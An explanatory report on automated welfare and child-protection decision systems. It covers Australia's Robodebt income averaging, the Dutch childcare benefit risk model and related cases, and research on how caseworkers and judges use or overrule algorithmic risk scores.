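Australia's Department of Human Services asked benefit recipients to explain discrepancies in their records and treated a failure to reply as proof that they owed money. From 2015 to 2019, it calculated many of these debts by dividing a person's earnings, taken from tax records, evenly across the fortnights in a year. Australians called the scheme Robodebt, although it used no machine learning and its central step was a division that a clerk could do by hand. The tax records were up to five years old, so the debts were not urgent, but the computer could issue them without an official looking at the case.

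### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The tax records gave only the total an employer had paid over a stated period, and an employer could state the whole tax year even for someone who had worked for half of it.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights they claim a benefit of $550 and truthfully report no earnings. The employer reports $26,000 for the whole year. Suppose also that recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. (The rates are invented, and the dollars are Australian.)

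| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim made | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

The department also charged a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435, although this person owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income while they had a job, but they claimed no benefits then, so this error does not reduce the debt. If the employer had given the actual dates of the job, the same calculation would have shown no overpayment.

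According to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published by The Conversation, many recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and students are especially likely to be affected by averaging because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Robodebt ignored the dates of people's wages, unlike Universal Credit, which hurt people by taking those dates too literally.

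Human Services knew before the launch that the method was unreliable. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses a later royal commission's findings. The figure does not show how large the differences were or whether averaging raised or lowered the debts.

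### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply details of each payment. Officers averaged earnings only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

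The royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what replaced this. The department wrote to recipients and told them to go online. The computer averaged the employer's figure if they did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy, or confirmed the figure. Nobody warned them that confirming it would lead to averaging. Someone who correctly confirmed that they had earned $26,000 that year could receive a debt as a result.

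After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. At that rate it would contact more than a million people a year, about 50 times the number of files that officers had reviewed.

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from officers to recipients, who had to disprove a debt by showing what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed or would not help. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who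 had gone through the online system.

The scheme's designers had thus decided for everyone a question that officers used to decide case by case. Putting staff back into the process did not solve the problem, because staff who have to apply an unlawful rule will still make unlawful decisions. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, introduced a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but averaging still featured in between 52% and 66% of debt calculations over the next few years.

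### The government's case for the scheme

Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who had been overpaid. The department had found 866,857 discrepancies in three years of records, and the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Some overpayments were certainly real, because people with irregular earnings easily make mistakes in reporting them.

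Human Services also argued that averaging was a long-standing practice and that it used averaged income only as a last resort, when a recipient had not supplied better information. The last-resort argument has some merit, because people could keep an overpayment by ignoring letters if an agency could never act without a reply. But the department could have asked employers, as it had done before. Since most people in the pilots had not responded, averaging was always likely to become the usual method. The department also could not infer from a missing reply which weeks someone had worked.

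The department defended the scheme's accuracy by reporting that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remainder a 20% error rate. That figure understated the errors, because the false debt of $5,850 in the example would count among the 80%.

### Warnings and tribunal rulings

In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefit law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Human Services told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would require a change in the law, and he approved further work on the plan. A Cabinet committee approved the version it received in March, which did not mention averaging. That version stated that no legislation was needed and that the way officials calculated overpayments would not change.

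Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers in early 2016 that the new process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. She wrote to the head of Human Services a year later, when the press was widely reporting false debts. By then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort, and held back the opinion from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet their concerns.

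In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited this report against critics for the next two years. According to the Australian Government's response to the royal commission, there were 220,439 reviews before early 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five people received their letters after the public outcry, when the main objections were already known.

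Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member held that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling that bound it. It obtained other evidence in the cases it lost and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal and ruled against the department, reports in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) that outside review corrected only 0.05% of the errors in Robodebts.

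The Department of Social Services received another warning in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that officials could not determine entitlement by averaging income. The department paid for the advice but never asked for a final version, and nobody acted on the draft.

### Amato and the refunds

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. After the first, Masterton, sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated the debt using other evidence and found that nothing was owed, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government settled with Amato, and the court declared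 that the averaged figures could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

Recipients began a class action the same day. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the department raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. In 2020 the government agreed to cancel the debts and repay $746 million to some 381,000 people who had already paid. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and paid $112 million in compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. That would be about $260 each if shared equally among the 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, after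 the royal commission revealed how much officials had known.

### The royal commission and the corruption inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, heard evidence from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide testified about how the debts had affected their sons. Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths, but the government had no figures on them.

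Holmes recommended that the government consider new laws that would give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, require plain-language explanations of how the systems work, and let independent experts examine the systems' rules. She also recommended a body to audit such systems. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*. It later investigated, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading other agencies. Mark Withnell of Human Services misled Social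 Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions to the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. ACOSS (2026), which represents welfare groups, said the outcome would be devastating for victims.

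The other four people, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, were cleared of corruption. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why a plan that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the corruption inquiry rejected this finding. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that he also argues ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. Ministers do have to rely on officials for technical detail, but Morrison had already received a written warning about the law.

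### Why nobody stopped it

Several people and institutions had the power to stop Robodebt, but they relied on one another's assurances. Ministers pointed to the Ombudsman, who had given substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services. The head of Social Services had signed the letter without checking whether the scheme was lawful and did not know about the 2014 advice. The tribunal members who had properly examined whether the scheme was lawful could set aside only the debts in front of them.

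The scheme was also financially attractive because it promised both greater efficiency and stricter enforcement. ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* explains that an agency which only delivers services has to find savings every year and can do so only in these two ways.

Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that political pressure tends to push American welfare systems towards control, and the argument also fits Robodebt. This is because officials can count the money a system saves and the violations it detects, but crises prevented by timely help are much harder to count. Ministers can also announce the savings and violations within a budget year. It usually takes a court, a new law or a scandal to push systems back. In Michigan, the MiDAS system falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud,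 and undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

The government's accounts could record harm as a saving. If the person in the example had paid the $5,850, the money would have looked like a recovered overpayment. If they had then been too frightened to claim the next time they lost a job, the government would have spent less, and no official would have known why. The Senate inquiry found that the scheme had made people less willing to deal with government services, but nobody can say how much support they went without.

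This argument better explains why the government approved Robodebt than why it kept the scheme for so long, because the savings were also disappointing. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. It saved an estimated $406 million and spent $971 million on running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of $565 million. Officials could see well before the end that they would miss the target. But by then ministers had defended the scheme in public and senior officials had vouched for it, so stopping would have meant admitting they were wrong. The royal commission also found that staff were afraid to give their superiors bad news. For example, a draft briefing on the poor response to the 2015 pilots was never sent to the head of the department.

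An agency planning a similar scheme could have officers recheck a random sample of debts by hand before it sends any demands, and publish the share that were wrong. Such a test protects people only if someone outside the department sees the result and has the power to stop the launch. Human Services made much the same comparison in 2014 and went ahead even though 95% of the results did not match.

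## Childcare benefit fraud scores in the Netherlands

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for staff to check. Staff decided what to pay, whereas Robodebt's computer could issue a debt without an official looking at the case. But the Dutch staff did not know why the model had picked a case, and they applied rules under which a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The resulting scandal brought down the government. The first ruinous debts came years before the model existed, although many accounts blame it for the whole scandal.

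### A model built over a holiday weekend

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, and it covers a larger share for poorer parents. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, paid parents in advance and settled the final amount later.

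On 21 April 2013 the television programme Brandpunt reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the Dutch benefits system. The benefits office was already planning a risk model with the consultancy Deloitte. Four days after the broadcast, managers decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, states that they wrote no functional design and did not assess the effect on privacy. Deloitte had assumed that the office was responsible for the privacy assessment. The work itself did not require this haste, because the model would run only once a month.

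### How the model scored parents

Before each month's payments, the office ran its draft decisions through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) explained the method to parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The inputs included the parent's income, age, number of children and existing benefit debts, whether they had a partner, and how far they lived from the childcare.

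Experienced staff proposed these indicators. The model compared thousands of past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave most weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups. If errors were more common among parents who lived over 10 km from their childcare, for example, a longer distance raised the score. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office selected as many of the highest-scoring applications as its staff had time to check, rather than using a fixed threshold.

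One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, but could not lead to selection by itself. Staff had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. Another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, showed how long someone had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën drew attention to this indicator's link with nationality only later, in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

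The office added the results of new reviews to the model's examples. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry concluded that this created a feedback loop in which the same groups, such as single mothers, were repeatedly selected for checks. The ministry, however, said that the examples also included randomly selected applications, and that nationality lost weight as the model received more correct applications from foreigners.

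Random selection helps only if staff label the examples correctly. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups contain an error. In the second group, however, 20% of the parents whose applications are correct do not answer a request for documents, and staff record those applications as incorrect too. The first group's recorded error rate is 10%, while the second group's is:

recorded error rate = 10% + (20% × 90%) = 28%

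A model trained on these records would give the second group higher scores, even though that group's applications were just as accurate. Nobody can say how far this happened in the real model. The inquiry could not reconstruct how that model worked, because the files it received from the ministry did not include the model or the results of its runs.

### What reviewers were left to judge

The office did not tell reviewers why the model had selected an application or how high it had scored. The reviewers checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

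Reviewers could not see the score, so it could not sway them, as in Britain's checks on Universal Credit advances. There is also no sign that Dutch reviewers used nationality directly. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) covers a sample of 1,200 files that the model had selected, half for childcare benefit and half for rent benefit, and none of the files mentioned nationality.

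But the office hid the reason for the score as well as the score itself. A reviewer who knew that the distance between home and nursery had raised the score could have asked the parent about it, and might have learned that the nursery was next to the parent's workplace. Without the reason, the reviewer had to look for any fault. Reviewers could judge whether an application met the rules, but not whether the suspicion that led to the check was reasonable.

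The results of the reviews look at first like evidence that the suspicions were sound. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 26,054 childcare cases from 2014 to 2019:

| Result of the review | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 24% |
| No change | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 7% |

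Staff could stop a benefit because documents were missing, even if the parent was entitled to the money. The law required the office to send a reminder before stopping the benefit of someone who had not fully answered its first letter. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where the benefit stopped, staff had sent a first letter but no reminder. In the sample that Dienst Toeslagen studied, parents contested 67 of 600 childcare reviews, and the office conceded in 46 of those 67.

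A review could also do harm while it was under way, because new applicants got nothing until a reviewer had finished, which sometimes took several months. Existing recipients kept their old payments during the review.

In 2021 the office tried a different method on 500 applications for rent benefit. The method looked for specific oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which may mean the tenant does not know which figure to enter. The reviewer knew why the system had selected the application and explained this to the applicant.

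### How a small mistake became a large debt

The model had no part in deciding how much a parent must repay. The office interpreted a 2005 law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid all their childcare costs were entitled to no benefit at all. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, the benefit is €10,800, and a parent can prove payments of only €11,900. Under a proportional rule:

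benefit due = €10,800 × 11,900 / 12,000 = €10,710

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,800 instead of €90. Three such years would produce a debt of €32,400. Some debts exceeded €100,000. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000.

Parliament had left a general hardship clause out of the law, although the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had urged it to include one. If the office also labelled a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them a payment plan based on what they could afford. In some periods it applied this label automatically to parents whose debts exceeded a certain amount.

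In group investigations, a tax authority team looked for childcare providers and other go-betweens that it suspected of organising fraud, and all the parents who used a suspected provider could come under suspicion. Gonçalves Tavares later read in her file how officials had discussed the parents at her provider, and told the inquiry that they wanted to punish all of them and set everything to zero. The office did not use the model to choose these investigations, but it added risk scores to tips to see whether many high-scoring parents were involved. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the model had not been used in the investigations, and corrected this four months later.

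The courts could have stopped the all-or-nothing rule. Judges in Rotterdam departed from it several times, but the highest court for these cases, part of the Council of State, always overturned their rulings on appeal. In October 2019 that court abandoned the rule without any change in the law. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry therefore concluded that the law had always allowed a milder reading. The judges knew what the parents had been accused of and had far more time than a reviewer, so neither time pressure nor hidden reasons can explain why they deferred to the authority.

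The benefits office had also agreed to recover €25 million a year by fighting fraud. When it fell short, it chose 2,000 more recipients for intensive checks. It moved staff from the department that handled objections to carry out the checks, so parents waited longer for an answer. An objection was supposed to take six weeks but sometimes took 18 months.

### How much of the scandal the algorithm explains

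Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made the risk model internationally known. The press release for that report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), said that the tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud "as a result" of the system. Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) described the model as a small but important part of the scandal, which is a more modest claim and the one the evidence supports.

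The first large repayment demands date from between 2008 and 2010, at least three years before the model came into use. The model selected 20,022 people for a childcare review from 2014 to 2019, and by January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them (22%) as victims of the scandal. They make up only about one in ten of the roughly 42,000 parents recognised by late 2025. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the count leaves out people selected in 2013 and anyone recognised after January 2024. Even so, most victims must have got into trouble in some other way.

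Dienst Toeslagen also compared 600 of the model's childcare cases with 600 that a simple rule had selected because the parent received a large benefit. Staff treated the two groups about equally harshly. They sent reminders to 32% of the parents in the model's group who had not fully replied, and to 7% in the other group. Later, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the other were recognised as victims, excluding 100 files in each group that the office had picked because the parents were known victims. The office was investigating its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the study. Because the office chose files by their outcome, the comparison cannot show whether the model selected more people who would lose their benefit.

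The simple rule was itself unfair, although anyone could understand it. It selected anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year, and because the benefit is largest for parents with low incomes, it mostly picked poor families and so pushed checks in the same direction as the model. In one high-risk group for which the inquiry published figures, 82% of families had an income below €20,000, compared with 7% of other recipients.

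The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Selecting people for review this way wrongs them even if the reviewer then finds no problem. In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations: using nationality in the model, keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and using nationality to look for organised fraud.

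The two parliamentary reports spread the blame more widely still. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the first report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. Only one of the 2024 inquiry's six main conclusions concerns the use of data. The model helps to explain whose applications staff checked, but a check could ruin a family because of the law and the way officials and judges applied it.

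### Resignation and compensation

Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, a month after the first report. More than 69,000 people eventually applied for compensation. The office responsible had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

Recognised victims get at least €30,000. The Dutch upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), reports that about 60% received the minimum and the average was about €40,400. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than €1.7 billion. These sums compensate for more than the money the office reclaimed, so they do not show how much parents had repaid.

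Correcting the mistakes has taken more than five years and is not finished, whereas reviewing a selected application usually took weeks or months. Almost 14,000 people objected to a refusal, according to answers to parliament published on berthub.eu. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) confirms that those claims were still under way in March 2026.

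### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a court stopped another Dutch system for finding welfare fraud. System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to flag people or addresses for investigation, and agencies used it in neighbourhoods they considered problematic. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

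The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report about them. So neither they nor the court could check or dispute the reasoning. The judges saw a real risk that SyRI would discriminate, though they did not find that it had. The risk arose because SyRI searched poor neighbourhoods and nobody outside the government could examine how it chose people there.

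By January 2018, the benefits office had agreed to add its childcare and rent risk scores to SyRI as two new indicators, preferably starting in Haarlem and Rotterdam, according to a ministry memo from that month cited by the Tweede Kamer's inquiry. An investigator following up a SyRI report would then have relied partly on scores that the benefits office did not show its own reviewers.

### Algorithm registers and Avola

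Dutch public bodies now describe many of their algorithms in online registers, which are meant to show citizens, journalists and regulators what the government uses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much one such register reveals. The register, from an unnamed Dutch city, lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is entitled to welfare.

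Unlike the childcare model, Avola applies the written conditions of welfare law, which legal experts have checked, and does not learn from past cases. In principle, a caseworker can therefore see which condition an applicant fails to meet. The register lists the data Avola uses, the laws it applies and how to complain. According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision.

The researchers asked eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how Avola fits into the city's work and what could go wrong. Together they identified dangers that nobody could have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusals, a gradual decline in the system's performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small. The city's participants managed Avola or the register and did not use the tool to decide cases, so the study offers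 little evidence of how caseworkers use it. But it shows that even when a register describes a system accurately, an applicant may be unable to tell what went wrong in their own case. The study also cites Rotterdam's court of auditors, which found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

A register may still be useful inside government, because officials have to find out which algorithms they use before they can list them. The 2024 inquiry went further, recommending that agencies give reasons whenever a risk model selects someone and that some checks never depend on risk scores.

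### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model, Smart Check, that would avoid the faults of earlier ones. It scored new welfare applications to decide which ones an official should investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, without discriminating. It later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw access to the project, and they published their findings in 2025.

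The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The designers chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so people could see what had raised a score. They trained it on the results of past investigations and tested it for bias before using it.

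In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants, even though nationality had been left out. The team then changed how much each past case counted in training, which largely removed the difference on the old data.

In 2023 the city tried the Smart Check model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Correcting a model on past cases does not guarantee fair results for new applicants, who may differ from the people officials investigated before. Smart Check also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The council representing the city's benefit recipients had opposed the system from early on, partly because it doubted that fraud was common enough to justify it.

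The city ended the project in late 2023, before the model became part of normal practice. Unlike the childcare model, which staff launched in a weekend and used for more than six years, Smart Check went through tests it could fail, and officials acted on the results. Caseworkers went back to choosing applications themselves. Their choices may also be biased, and the city would have to test them the same way to find out.

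## Studies of how people use and overrule algorithmic advice

Amsterdam tested its fraud model against caseworkers who chose cases on their own, but most agencies want staff to take the computer's advice when it is good and reject it when it is bad. Economists and computer scientists have measured how well people do this, mainly in American child protection offices and bail courts, where there are records of the computer's advice, the official's decision and what happened afterwards.

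### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The first version used records about everyone in the household to estimate how likely each child was to be reported again or removed from home. Workers saw the highest score for any child. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

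For a time, a database fault fed zeros into the tool, so some families got the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led to the county opening a case, compared with 15% in the other group.

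Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with exaggerated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. Some of the wrongly marked families might have been investigated even without the mark, because of what the caller said.

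Workers responded to the tool, so simply ignoring it does not explain why they appeared to catch errors. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score put them in the group that needed approval to close.

The workers were well placed to check the tool because they had heard the caller, could open the family's records, which still held the correct information, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The fault was also one that someone with the right records could notice. If a model draws a bad conclusion from correct records, as the Dutch childcare model may have done, the official has no discrepancy to find.

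### Two comparisons of racial disparity

A paper from 2022 called *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated their calculations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these shares of children whose families were, or would have been, investigated:

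| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was much smaller than the tool's would have been, but it had hardly changed since before the tool was introduced. "Reduce" in the paper's title therefore describes a comparison with a hypothetical system in which the tool decided alone. That system would have investigated 58% of all children, a higher rate than the workers' for either Black or white children, and the gap can be larger when the overall rate is higher. The higher rate does not explain the whole difference, because the tool alone would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16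 times for the workers.

The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They examined 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, this gap was 3.3 points smaller. The racial gap in the rate of children removed from home within three months fell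 by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

These estimates assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and the trends before 2016 are consistent with that. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. The figures from Stapleton and colleagues, which count children instead of reports and cover a shorter period, show a fall of only 0.7 points.

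Both papers can be right. Workers who use the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the tool alone would, and more equally than they did without it. But the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was concentrated among families with high scores, whom the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. Much of it may therefore have come from limiting the workers' discretion.

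### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

American judges often see a risk score and a recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges frequently override the recommendation. They measured the results like this:

effect of a judge's overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

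Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The release rate has to be the same because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if the judge is no better at predicting it.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, including ten whom the judge detained. Researchers can't observe what those ten would have done, but because the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, they can estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. If they estimate that 14 of the algorithm's 80 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 17.5%, and the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

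In the real data, overrides added 2.4 points on average, an increase of 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges had much the same experience and politics as the weaker ones, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, as far as the court's data could show. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They became much more likely to detain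 low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

In 2019, Green and Chen ran online experiments in which members of the public made predictions with an algorithm's help. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise such research as finding that people may predict better with this help but still do worse than the algorithm alone, and that they may use its advice in ways that widen racial disparities.

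This is strong evidence against assuming that an override corrects a mistake, but it is less clear how far it applies outside bail. The law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. But a benefit officer who makes an exception for a sick claimant may be right even if the system correctly predicted that the claimant would miss a deadline.

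### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool similar to Allegheny's in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five child protection workers discussed new reports and decided unanimously which families to investigate. For a random selection of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

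The researchers then checked hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had used. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower. By comparison, children taken into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children. The evidence is moderately strong. If the tool had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time for the index and about 7% of the time for injuries.

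The teams investigated as many families as before, and no more high-scoring families, so they did not achieve this by following the score. But the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than equivalent children in the other group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. In the families they did investigate, they found injuries in about 11% of children instead of 6%.

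When a score was available, the teams wrote more in their notes about custody, other children in the home and recent changes. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a quick summary of the history left workers more time to think about the family's current situation.

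The law did not allow a trial of the tool alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, it did no better than the teams that used it, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

The researchers also considered requiring teams to investigate every family with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 but whom the team did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it. So once teams could see the scores, compulsory investigations would have caught few children the teams were missing.

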